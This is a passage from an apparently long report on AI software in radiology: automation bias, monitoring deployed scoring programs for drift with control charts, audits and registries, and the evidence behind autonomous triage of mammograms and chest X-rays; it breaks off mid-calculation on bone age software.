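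One simple measure is to tell second readers whether the first reading came from a person or software. In Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, second readers corrected 19.1% of cases when they knew this and 13.6% when they didn't. They were also about twice as likely to overturn a wrong reading by the software as an equally wrong one by a colleague. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a different experiment, in which wrong advice misled physicians to a similar extent whether they thought it came from AI or a human expert. Automation bias may therefore be partly a general habit of deferring to advice.

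### Uncertainty flags

Software can also flag its own unreliable scores so that clinicians know where to look more closely. At the 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, researchers presented a mammography system that sorts its results into three zones. Two zones are for positive or negative results that the software classes as reliable, and the third is for results where radiologists are advised to rely on their own assessment.

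Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports that radiologists' average sensitivity was 61.7% without software, 73.3% with ordinary software and 95% with the three zones. Specificity, positive predictive value and AUC did not differ significantly. A gain of more than 20 points over ordinary software would be remarkable, but it is strange that the AUC didn't clearly improve as well. The study may have been too small to show it, or the radiologists may simply have recalled more women. Judging from the other figures, about half the women also seem to have had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in screening. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said that the system needs larger studies with more varied patients.

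A good flag gives the clinician a reason to override that picks out the machine's errors, which the override calculation requires and clinicians usually lack. The flag's value depends on whether the software is wrong more often when it reports low confidence. A hospital can check this during acceptance testing by comparing error rates inside and outside the uncertain zone. The flag cannot catch errors that the software makes while reporting high confidence. In Rainey and colleagues' study, the program missed an abnormality on one examination while reporting 99.3% confidence that there was none.

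RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) lists other possible safeguards, such as making users feel accountable for their decisions and teaching them how the system produces its results.

### How far the laboratory results apply

Most of these experiments contained far more errors than a clinician would meet at work. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their suggestions wrong after the first ten, and Rainey and colleagues' software failed on 43% of examinations. In the eye-tracking study, the software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. The extra errors keep the number of images manageable, as in enriched test sets, but they make the total harm in an experiment a poor guide to the total harm in a clinic.

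A rough calculation shows how much the software's error rate matters. Suppose readers' sensitivity falls by 32 percentage points on the cancers that the software misses, as it did in the eye-tracking study. If the software misses 35% of cancers, as in that test set, readers' sensitivity on the other cancers must rise by 17 points to keep their overall sensitivity the same. If it misses 10%, the rise needed is less than 4 points.

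The final results of MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, suggest that the benefits of AI support can outweigh its harms in practice. Radiologists may well have overlooked some cancers because the software gave a low score, but screening with AI support found more cancers overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard reading, and that specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 with standard reading.

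However, each error could be harder to catch when errors are rare. Volunteers who see several bad suggestions in an hour have reason to become suspicious, and in Rainey and colleagues' study their trust fell from about 4 to 3.3 on a scale of 0 to 5. A radiologist who has seen 200 correct scores in a row has no such reason. Volunteers also know that their mistakes won't harm a patient, which could make them more careless or more willing to go along with the software.

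The results may not carry over to other kinds of image either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) notes that nobody has tested how sonographers respond to deliberately wrong suggestions while they scan. None of the experiments described here used joint damage scores. The nearest comparison is the Brixia trial, in which residents began to resist errors once they reached about a sixth of the scale. On the Sharp/van der Heijde scale, a sixth would be about 75 points, far more than most patients ever score. Rheumatologists would presumably notice much smaller errors by looking at individual joints, but how much smaller is unknown.

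## Monitoring the system while it is in use

A rheumatologist looking at one hand film can't tell that the software now scores every patient two points higher than it did last year. Detecting a shift like that requires systemic oversight, which means reviewing many scores together. Hospitals need it because a system that passed its acceptance test can later start making errors even if nobody has changed it.

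### How a tested system goes wrong

In 2023, researchers in north-east Scotland reported running a commercial program, Mia, on stored mammograms from 55,916 visits to the region's breast screening service. The images came from five machines of the same make and model. At the manufacturer's preset threshold, Mia would have flagged 47.7% of the women for recall, whereas the service had recalled 5.0%. The manufacturer then used part of the data to set a higher threshold for the site.

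With the new threshold, the share of women Mia would have recalled each month jumped suddenly on four of the five machines, from between 8.3% and 13.2% to between 23.8% and 38.6%. Using the technical data stored in each image's header, the researchers traced the jump to an update of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The four machines had received the update at different times, and Mia itself had not changed.

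The update did not worsen the human readers' performance. The first radiologist to read each mammogram had a monthly recall rate of 3.8% to 6.9% before the update and 2.5% to 7.9% after it, and sensitivity rose from 85% to 88%. Someone looking at the new images would therefore have had little reason to suspect a problem. The manufacturer eventually set two thresholds for Mia on its scale of 0 to 1, 0.27 for the old machine software and 0.43 for the new. With these thresholds, Mia would have caught 91.4% of the cancers found at screening and recalled 13.0% of women, still more than twice the first reader's rate.

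*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement of five radiology societies, cites this case but attributes the jump to an update of the AI tool. The difference matters because a hospital that retests only after updating the tool would have missed the problem.

The AUC can hide a shift in a program's scores. If a new scanner raises every score by the same amount, sensitivity rises and specificity falls, but ill people still outscore healthy people just as often, so the AUC stays the same. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, set a breast cancer program's threshold on images from one maker's scanners and then ran it on images from three others. The AUC held up, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity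 shifted each time. On the worst of the three, Youden's index was 0.30, but it rose to 0.65 after the researchers adjusted the program's scores. A simulated update that sharpened the images also shifted the balance at once.

The mix of patients also changes. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, which suddenly changed how common some diseases were. A program that looks for tuberculosis would have processed many more images of lungs clouded by something else. Updates to the scoring program can also raise or lower its scores, as they did with the two tuberculosis products.

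Sometimes the software receives no images. When the same Scottish health board tested screening software on live cases in 2023, it found that images from 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, had never reached the program. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* traces this to an old coding error that ended the mammographer's session after 30 minutes without activity. The program could not read another 1,260 examinations, because they met its exclusion criteria. Women whose images went missing had cancer about as often as the others, so average results from the remaining cases would not have revealed the gap, and finding it required counting the examinations without a score.

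### What to track, and how soon it helps

No single figure covers all these failures, and the most informative ones take longest to arrive.

| Signal | When it is available | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations without a score | Same day | Images that never reach the software | Wrong scores |
| Input properties, such as scanner model and software version | Same day | Changed equipment or protocols | Changes that the image header doesn't record |
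| Score distribution and flag rate | Days to weeks | Shifts that affect many images | A few more missed cancers |
| Override rate | Weeks | Errors that clinicians can see | Errors that clinicians accept |
| Audit sample | Weeks to months | Errors that nobody noticed at the time | Rare errors |
| Outcomes | Months to years | Missed disease | Anything recent |

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, tracks 17 programs it built itself. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week. Automatic alerts report crashes every day. Once a week the team checks the number of runs, the failures and the properties of the images, and it gets an alert whenever a scanner model appears for the first time. Once a year it reviews each program in full and asks users what they think of it.

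Counting how often each program runs per week has proved useful to the hospital's team. The counts for two programs dropped to zero. In one case, someone had renamed a series of MRI images, so they no longer matched the rule that sends them to the software. In the other, a change in the hospital's computer systems had cut the connection. Before the team began monitoring in earnest in 2024, it often learned of such gaps from radiologists who were waiting for results.

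Some patterns appear only over a longer period. One of the Mayo programs outlines arteries in the head and neck on CT scans. Specialists reported its crashes one by one, and each looked like a separate problem. The annual review showed that many came from the very large images and thin slices produced by a new type of scanner.

### A control chart for the flag rate

Overseers need a rule for telling a real change from ordinary variation. Factories have long used control charts for this. A control chart plots a rate over time between two limits, and a point outside the limits triggers an investigation. For a normal rate p and n examinations per point, the usual limits are

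p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Suppose a hospital runs 200 examinations a day through a scorer that normally flags 10% of them. The standard deviation of the daily rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points, so limits set three standard deviations either side of 10% are about 3.6% and 16.4%. If the true rate rises to 14%, the hospital has 40% more patients to follow up, but the rate on any one day has only about a one in six chance of crossing the upper limit. If the hospital instead calculates the rate over a five-day week of 1,000 examinations, the limits narrow to 7.2% and 12.8%, and the weekly rate has about an 85% chance of crossing the upper one.

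Tighter limits would catch the rise sooner but cause more false alarms. With limits at two standard deviations, about one point in 22 falls outside by chance, or about one false alarm a month on a daily chart. At three standard deviations, about one in 370 does. People soon stop investigating alarms that are usually false.

Dividing the data, for example by scanner, often helps more. Suppose the rise to 14% comes from one scanner out of five, whose flag rate jumped from 10% to 30% after an update while the others stayed the same. If the five are equally busy, that scanner handles 200 examinations a week, so its own weekly limits are 3.6% and 16.4%, and 30% is far outside them. The Scottish machines received their updates at different times, so a chart that combined all five would have shown a gradual rise instead of four sharp jumps.

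Charting the average score also helps, because the flag rate doesn't reflect how far each score is from the threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve and all rise by the same amount, a shift that raises the flag rate from 10% to 14% moves the daily average by 2.8 of its own standard deviations and the daily flag rate by 1.9 of its own.

The baseline for the flag rate has to stay fixed. Mayo bases its limits for run counts on data from before the current year, which makes sense because the number of scans changes. If a hospital did the same with its flag rate, a drift of one percentage point a year would become part of each new baseline and never cause an alarm. The acceptance test and the first weeks of normal use together give a better baseline.

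Even a perfect chart of the flag rate reveals little about missed disease. Among 1,000 screening mammograms that include 6 cancers, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% removes an average of 0.6 flags. If the software still flags the same share of healthy women, the flag rate drops from 10% to 9.94%, a change too small to see on a chart.

### Overrides as a signal

Overrides are easier to collect than confirmed diagnoses because clinicians override results as they work. In their joint practice parameter for imaging AI, the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine suggest tracking how often users override or change results. A high rate may mean that the program is failing or that users need more training.

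A change in how clinicians respond to a program's output can reflect a change in the program or in how people use it. At Mayo, radiologists can accept a program's output, send it for correction or reject it, and one week the number of these responses for a body composition program rose sharply. The program was working properly, but a new user had been responding to its results when they meant to respond to another program's. A falling override rate could likewise mean that the software has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking it.

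Override rates also react weakly to errors. Suppose clinicians override a third of the machine's wrong scores and 2% of its correct ones. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, the override rate is

0.05 × 1/3 + 0.95 × 0.02 ≈ 3.6%

If the machine's error rate doubles to 10%, the override rate rises only to 5.1%. With 1,000 scores a week, the upper control limit is 5.3%, so the doubling would usually not trigger an alarm that week. Small errors are even less likely to affect the override rate noticeably, because clinicians rarely override them. The rate is most useful when the log also records the scanner, the user and the reason. Reviewers can learn much more from ten overrides with the note "implant" than from ten without a note.

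### Audit samples

An audit sample is a set of cases drawn at random for someone to read again, ideally without seeing the machine's score. It can reveal errors that everyone accepted at the time, but a small sample can easily miss rare ones. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with finding no errors. An audit of 300 cases that finds no errors shows only that the error rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is probably below 0.05% takes about 6,000 cases without an error.

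Suppose a site screens 10,000 women a year, 60 of whom have cancer. An error rate of 1% would mean 100 errors a year, which is more than the number of cancers, so an audit of 300 mammograms could find no errors even if the software missed every cancer. At a sensitivity of 90%, the software would miss 6 cancers a year, or 0.06% of examinations, so an audit would have to cover most of the site's work to detect a serious decline.

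Auditors can find more errors by reading more of the cases where errors are likely. Suppose 9,000 unflagged mammograms include 6 missed cancers, 5 of which are among the 1,000 with scores just below the threshold. A random 500 of the 9,000 would contain 0.3 missed cancers on average, and a random 500 of those 1,000 would contain 2.5. The auditors still need to read some cases with very low scores, to find any cancers the software rated as very unlikely. To estimate the overall error rate, they have to weight each group by its share of all cases.

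For a graded score, an audit can measure a shift in the average instead of counting rare errors. AuRA's scores typically differed from the Turku radiologist's by about 23.6 points. The average of 100 such differences has a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so an audit of 100 films would detect a shift of about 7 points. Detecting a shift of 2 points would take about 1,250 films, or 144 in a clinic where most patients have mild damage and the typical difference is 8 points.

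But the auditor who rereads the films may have started scoring differently, rather than the machine. Mahmood and colleagues point out that monitoring should cover clinicians' performance as well as the software's. One way to check is to mix some films from earlier audits in with the new ones. If the auditor also scores the old films higher than before, the change is in the auditor's scoring.

As a separate check, Brady and colleagues suggest keeping a fixed set of images, including difficult and borderline cases, and rerunning it through the software. Any change in the scores means the software or its settings have changed. This check would not have detected the change in Scotland, which was in the new images.

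### Waiting for outcomes

Mahmood and colleagues recommend comparing the software's results with confirmed diagnoses, just as American rules already require mammography clinics to compare their readings with biopsy results every year. These comparisons provide the best evidence about missed disease, but a single site produces very little of it.

Take the site with 60 cancers a year. At a sensitivity of 90%, the software should find 54 of them, with a standard deviation of

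√(60 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 2.3

If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the software finds 48 cancers a year on average instead of 54. This drop is about 2.6 standard deviations, which is still inside the usual control limits. Even after a full year, a control chart would have slightly less than an even chance of showing that the software now misses twice as many cancers. Over two years the shortfall is 12 cancers, or about 3.7 standard deviations, and the chart would probably show it. The true delay is longer because the site also has to wait for missed cancers to come to light.

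If ten such sites use the same software version and pool their results, their combined data will include 100 cancers in two months. A fall in the detection rate from 90% to 80% would mean 10 fewer cancers found, or 3.3 standard deviations. Pooling helps only if the problem affects most of the sites, as a bad update would, because the average would hide a fault in one hospital's scanner.

### Detecting drift without confirmed diagnoses

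Because diagnoses arrive so late, researchers have looked for warnings in the images and scores. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (2026), a review in the journals of the Radiological Society of North America, mainly proposes measuring whether the inputs and outputs stay stable over time and how far the predictions have moved from those at the start of use. The software's uncertainty can then help reviewers choose which cases to examine first. Chow and colleagues describe another proposal, by Venugopal and colleagues, to run two similar programs alongside the one in use and look for cases where its results differ from theirs.

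Such methods detect changes, but not all changes are harmful. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested this with two networks that read chest X-rays. Each network turns an image into 1,024 internal numbers, then combines them into its predictions. Badea and colleagues altered the internal numbers without changing the predictions or anything else a clinician would see. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

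The researchers also altered the images in 30 ways, for example by blurring, rotating or brightening them. The internal monitor gave an alarm in 97% of these tests and the output monitor in 52%. The change in the average predicted probability was the best predictor of how much the accuracy of the probabilities would fall, but a measure of the internal numbers was better at predicting a fall in AUC. A hospital that can afford only one of these monitors should probably start with the outputs, because patients' care depends on them, but accuracy can fall even when the outputs are stable. Neither network had reached the AUC of 0.75 that the researchers wanted before they began, so the percentages may not apply to commercial products.

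Roschewitz and colleagues corrected the drift automatically. Their method replaces each score from a new scanner with the score that had the same rank on the old one. For example, a score higher than 90% of the new scores becomes the score that was higher than 90% of the old ones. This restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity using as few as 250 new cases, without needing their diagnoses. By comparison, the Scottish researchers gave the manufacturer 200 confirmed cancers to set the first local threshold.

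The method works if only the images have changed, but it can do harm if the patients have changed too. Suppose a chest program normally flags 10% of people, all of them ill, and an outbreak raises the share of ill people to 20%. Matching the ranks would bring the flag rate back to 10%, leaving half of the ill people unflagged. The correction also makes a chart of the flag rate useless, because it keeps the rate constant whatever happens, so a hospital that uses it needs to chart the uncorrected scores.

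### What to do when a limit is crossed

Brady and colleagues ask hospitals to decide in advance whom to notify about a problem, what action to take, and how to work while someone looks for the cause. Otherwise a busy department is likely to carry on as usual until it has an explanation.

The physicist or data analyst first verifies the alarm, preferably the same day, by checking the counts, breaking them down by scanner and site, and looking for changes in the image headers. They also rerun the stored images. If those get the same scores as before, the software is unchanged, and the cause is probably in the new images, the patients or the way the staff work. A radiologist can meanwhile reread some of the affected cases to see whether the new scores are wrong.

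If a problem affects only one group of images, the hospital can stop using the software for those images instead of turning it off entirely. When the Mayo team traced its program's crashes to large images, it stopped sending the program images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or with slices thinner than half a millimeter, and began developing a new version to handle them. Excluding these images also saved time, because the program had often run for over an hour on them before failing.

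Suspending the software makes sense when the cause of its errors is unknown or the errors could seriously harm patients. But the hospital should compare the software with what would replace it. If its sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 85% and clinicians reach 80% without it, they would miss more disease with it turned off. They would also need more time. Mayo's specialists took a median of 44 minutes to outline the arteries themselves, compared with 19 minutes to correct the program's outline. A hospital without staff for the extra work can't realistically suspend its software, so it should plan for a suspension before it comes to depend on the software.

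The overseer then reports the problem to the manufacturer, the clinicians who used the scores, and any authority the law requires. Brady and colleagues want every manufacturer to name a contact for such reports. The hospital also has to deal with the patients already scored. If an alarm comes after five working days at 200 examinations a day, there are 1,000 such patients, and those whose scores were too low are the most urgent. Once the software or threshold has been corrected, the IT team can rescore the stored images and give the clinicians a list of patients whose result has changed.

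Before the software returns to normal use, it needs another acceptance test on images from the changed equipment or patient population. The same applies to a new version of the software, even if nothing has gone wrong. ACR's practice parameter recommends that manufacturers tell customers before a new version is installed, and that practices keep a list of every program in use with its version number. Mahmood and colleagues want manufacturers to state how much the results may change after an upgrade.

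The images kept from the first acceptance test are especially useful for checking an update, because both the old and new versions can score them. Suppose the old version caught 125 of 139 cancers and the new one catches 116. If the two results came from different sets of patients, the difference could easily be due to chance. If both versions score the same patients, the testers can look at the cancers on which they disagree. Suppose the new version misses 10 that the old one caught and catches only 1 that the old one missed. Chance would produce such an uneven split only about once in 85 tests, so the hospital would have good reason to refuse the update.

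### Recommendations, registries and actual practice

Brady and colleagues wrote their statement on behalf of the radiology societies of the United States, Canada, Europe, and Australia and New Zealand, and the Radiological Society of North America. They ask hospitals to re-evaluate every AI program on new local cases at least once a year, and sooner if the program is risky or its inputs have changed. They prefer continuous monitoring where possible, and consider it essential before any software works without a radiologist.

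A yearly check is a low minimum. At 200 examinations a day, a fault that begins just after one check could affect about 50,000 examinations before the next. Brady and colleagues acknowledge the delay, but say that continuous monitoring is too expensive for most hospitals to develop alone and may not yet suit programs that measure quantities. Nobody routinely makes a second measurement to compare with the output of such programs. For example, few clinics would have a rheumatologist also score every film for joint damage.

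Registries are meant to share the cost of monitoring among sites. ACR launched one called Assess-AI in November 2024. Participating sites send it the software's results, details of the scanner and patient, and the text of the radiologist's report with the patient's name removed. Sites can then see how often the software and the reports agree, and compare themselves with similar sites. ACR (2026) lists 12 uses the registry covers, including bone age and breast density, and says sites can investigate disagreements locally. Fees range from $1,500 for the smallest practices to $12,500 for the largest.

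*ACR's Assess-AI FAQs* say that a language model reads each report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist found a hemorrhage. ACR calls the answer a "surrogate ground truth" and acknowledges that language models make mistakes. Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025) also used ChatGPT to extract findings from reports, in a study of 332,809 head CT scans, 13,569 of which a commercial program had flagged for bleeding. If a language model misread 1% of that many reports, it would create about 3,300 false disagreements. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) describes a system that combines several language models, which could reduce such errors if the models don't all make the same ones.

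The main problem is that the reports aren't independent of the software, and better reading of the reports wouldn't solve it. If a radiologist follows a wrong score, the registry counts the score as a success, and some of the disagreements it counts will be the radiologists' errors. The registry is therefore better for detecting a change than for measuring accuracy. If agreement falls at one hospital and stays the same at 50 others using the same software version, the cause is probably local.

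It is hard to say how many hospitals monitor their software. In a 2022 survey that Chow and colleagues cite, 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the software's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis. In Britain, 54% of hospital trusts and health boards reported using AI tools in radiology in 2023, but the national registry of these tools is voluntary and records only where hospitals use them, not how well they perform.

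Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States in 2024. Most of the radiologists' AI projects were not yet in full clinical use. They usually monitored the software by going back and comparing its results with the radiology reports by hand, and few used statistical methods. Many lacked time and staff for monitoring, colleagues didn't reliably record the errors they saw, and some manufacturers couldn't explain how to monitor their products. Even the Mayo Clinic, which has far more resources than most hospitals, put its first program into use in 2019 but began systematic monitoring only in 2024.

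## How the clinician's role changes when software reports some images alone

Weak monitoring does less harm while a clinician still reads every image. Under autonomous triage, the software reports clearly normal examinations and nobody reads them, so monitoring has to catch errors that a reader might have noticed. The clinician's role can change in several steps before autonomous triage, and with each step the clinician sees less and different errors go unnoticed.

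### From sole reader to supervisor

A radiologist who reads alone sees the whole image, including findings nobody asked about. The radiologist's unnoticed errors come to light only if the patient falls ill or someone looks at the image again. When two radiologists read separately, as in most European breast screening, a disagreement exposes some of these errors at once.

When the software's score appears beside the image, the radiologist still sees every image but no longer gives an independent opinion. If the radiologist accepts a wrong score, there is no disagreement between the two that would help someone find the error later.

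Software can also replace one of two readers. The radiologist then reads without seeing the score, so a disagreement again shows that one of them is wrong. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated this with Google's mammography software on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. Using the software as the second reader cut reading time by 32% and raised cancer detection by 17.7%. However, the screening program loses anything the second radiologist would have caught that the software can't. When the researchers ran the software on live cases at 12 sites, its scores had shifted and it needed new thresholds.

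An arbiter sees only the examinations on which the readers disagree. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a screening service where software checked mammograms that two radiologists had already cleared, and an arbiter reviewed the ones it flagged as suspicious. The extra check found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, most of them small or invasive. But an arbiter never sees a cancer that both the radiologists and the software missed. Arbiters also get a distorted view of the software's accuracy, because they see its disputed flags and none of the thousands of mammograms it read correctly.

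The supervisor of a program sees rates, charts and a sample of images. If the software misses a cancer in an examination it reports alone, and that examination isn't in the sample, the supervisor won't know until the woman has symptoms or returns for her next screening. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that hospitals also lose their usual discrepancy audits, since there is no radiologist's report to compare with. They suggest that radiologists report an audit sample of the X-rays the software classified as normal.

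### Vara's certificate

On September 2, 2026, the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced a European certificate for autonomous triage in breast screening. Its software may report mammograms it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist reading them, and at least one radiologist reads every other examination. The certificate covers organized screening programs and excludes women who come to a clinic with symptoms. Vara describes it as the first of its kind for breast imaging worldwide. Less than a year earlier, Vara (2025) had announced a certificate for the software as an independent second reader.

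The company attributes the new certificate largely to a monitoring system called Autonomous-Triage Monitoring (ATMON). ATMON sets each site's operating point, the balance between sensitivity and specificity that its thresholds produce, and checks that it doesn't drift. It also tracks changes in the mammography machines, the health of the computer system, daily performance signals, and the rates of cancer detection and recall. When these signals move outside set limits, ATMON switches the site back to having radiologists read every image.

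Jonas Muff, who runs Vara, argues that algorithm accuracy was no longer the main obstacle, because several products had done well in prospective studies. He says the industry lacked a way to notice when performance shifts at a new site, on new machines or in a different age group. Vara says it has tracked every clinical case since 2019. Muff also points out that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal and that programs have too few radiologists to keep reading all of them twice. He doesn't expect programs to switch immediately, but says guideline writers now have a real product to consider.

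Muff compares autonomous triage to an aircraft's autopilot, which handles the long, stable parts of a flight and returns control to the pilots when necessary. But pilots are already in the cockpit when the autopilot disconnects, whereas a screening program whose clinicians have stopped reading half its mammograms may have no one available to resume reading them.

The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* raises several doubts. The most important is that PRAIM, the large German study that Vara cites as evidence, tested a different way of using the software. Vara also hasn't named the organization that assessed the software for the certificate, and its figures for its share of the German screening program vary from roughly 50% to more than 60%. The article wrongly says that Vara's figure of 461,818 women doesn't appear in the published study, where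 it is the number left after exclusions.

### What PRAIM tested

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use Vara's viewing software for it. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the software. Vara initiated the study, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

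The software tagged the least suspicious examinations, about 57% of the total, as normal. It also identified the most suspicious 1.5% but did not flag them at first. If a radiologist judged one of these normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could then change the reading or keep it.

In the AI group, 3,959 examinations were suspicious enough for an alert, and radiologists saw the alert for 2,233 of them. They accepted 1,077 of these alerts (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all the cancers found in the group. Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. If cancer was a tenth as common among them as among the accepted ones, radiologists rejected about 22 correct alerts. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check after two to three years of follow-up.

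After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The raw detection rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0, because some radiologists read the examinations tagged normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which put more of the likely cancers into the comparison group. To correct for this, which wouldn't have been necessary in a randomized trial, the researchers gave more weight to comparisons where the same pairs of radiologists read both with and without the software. Several other methods gave similar results.

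More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that hasn't spread into the surrounding tissue and may never spread. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. The higher detection rate therefore benefits patients only if finding these early cancers prevents later disease.

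PRAIM can't show directly how safe autonomous triage is, because radiologists still read the examinations that the software tagged normal. They found 20 cancers among these in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read those examinations. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Radiologists would have done 56.7% fewer readings.

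That calculation assumes that the radiologists found what careful readers would have found, but the normal tag may have made them less careful. They spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged normal and 67 seconds on any other. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 examinations tagged normal in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the comparison group, where the viewer didn't show the tag. At the higher rate, they would have found 36 such cancers in the AI group instead of 20. Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 20, and the groups weren't randomized, so this is only weak evidence that the tag caused misses. Even 16 more missed cancers would be far fewer than the 204 found after alerts.

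A Spanish trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues comes closer to the mode that Vara can now offer. It was a paired comparison of double human reading with a partly autonomous strategy, in which software first assigned each mammogram a risk (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Excluding low-risk examinations from human reading cut the workload by 63.6% among 31,301 women, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. *When the Robot Says "You're Fine" and Is Actually Right* (2026) reports a 15.2% increase in cancers found. The trial is better evidence for autonomous triage in general than PRAIM, though each product still needs its own test.

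*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 stored examinations, in which triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. In PRAIM, the software tagged 45 of 2,881 cancers (1.6%) as normal. At these rates, a program that finds 300 cancers a year would miss five to eight that radiologists would have caught.

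### Faults that ATMON could miss

ATMON should be good at detecting sudden changes like the one in Scotland, where an update to the mammography machines raised a program's scores. The share of examinations classified as normal would have dropped within days, and ATMON also tracks changes to the machines.

A slow increase in missed cancers is much harder to detect. Suppose a program screens 50,000 women a year and the software reports half of their images alone. At PRAIM's overall rate of 1.7 per 10,000, the software would miss about 4 cancers a year that radiologists would have found. If a fault tripled this number, the program would find about 9 fewer cancers a year. It normally finds about 300, with a chance standard deviation of about 17, so a control chart of the detection rate would not show the loss.

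An audit sample of 5% of the unread examinations wouldn't help much either, because even after the fault it would contain fewer than one of these missed cancers a year on average. ATMON therefore depends on detecting the cause of a fault, such as new equipment or a shift in scores, before anyone can count its effects. Vara's announcement and Muff's post don't give the limits that trigger a return to human reading, so a screening program would need to ask what those limits are and what size of fault they can detect.

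### ChestLink and normal chest X-rays

Vara's certificate had a precedent in chest X-rays. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification for ChestLink, which reports X-rays that show no abnormalities. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* describes how a hospital starts to use it. The company first runs the software on stored X-rays to see what share it could report. The software then writes preliminary reports, which Oxipit's staff and the hospital's radiologists check. It reports alone only after these checks, and an analytics page lists what it has reported each day.

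ChestLink handles only the easiest cases. Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* estimates that up to 80% of chest X-rays in primary care are normal, but that ChestLink can automate up to 30% of the work. At those rates, radiologists would still read 70 of every 100 X-rays, and 50 of those 70 would be normal. They would stay familiar with normal images, but many would spend much of their day on them.

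Oxipit says that ChestLink processed more than 500,000 X-rays in supervised pilots, and that its 99% sensitivity "translated to zero clinically relevant errors." If a fifth of those X-rays were abnormal, for example, 99% sensitivity would mean about 1,000 missed abnormalities, and Oxipit's claim would hold only if none of them were clinically relevant. The claim therefore depends on who judged their relevance, and on what grounds.

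Nash and colleagues explain that radiologists have no standard definition of a normal chest X-ray. Some studies exclude any sign of long-standing disease, while others accept minor changes, so the share of X-rays a product labels normal depends partly on the definition. In studies that set the threshold for a sensitivity above 99%, specificity was between 28% and 67%, so the software left at least a third of the normal X-rays for radiologists.

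A correct report can also be insufficient. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist who knows the history can recommend one, but software that analyzes only the image can't. When software reports the X-ray alone, the doctor who ordered it has to recognize that the patient may still need a CT scan after a normal result.

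Certification doesn't show how widely hospitals use the autonomous mode. Oxipit expected the first fully autonomous operation in early 2023. In February 2025 the diagnostics company Unilabs chose Oxipit's chest X-ray tools for its European network, according to the law firm Sorainen. But a hospital can buy such tools and still have a radiologist read every image. Britain still requires a person to sign each report.

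### Bone age software that users rarely override

Bone age software has been around for longer. The Danish company Visiana launched BoneXpert in 2009 and designed it to replace the radiologist's rating completely. The program estimates a separate age for each of 21 finger, hand and forearm bones and averages them. In children over 7, it discards any bone that differs from the average by more than 2.4 years, and if fewer than eight bones remain, it gives no rating. It rejects about 3% of images. Breast software can't check itself in this way because a mammogram doesn't contain 21 separate measurements of the same thing.

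Thodberg, Thodberg and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology*, give the program's typical error as 0.63 years compared with one reader and 0.45 years compared with the average of six. If the two comparisons involved similar children and the errors are unrelated, these figures are enough to separate the software's error, s, from a single reader's, r:

s² + r² = 0.63²

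s² + r²/6 = 0.45²

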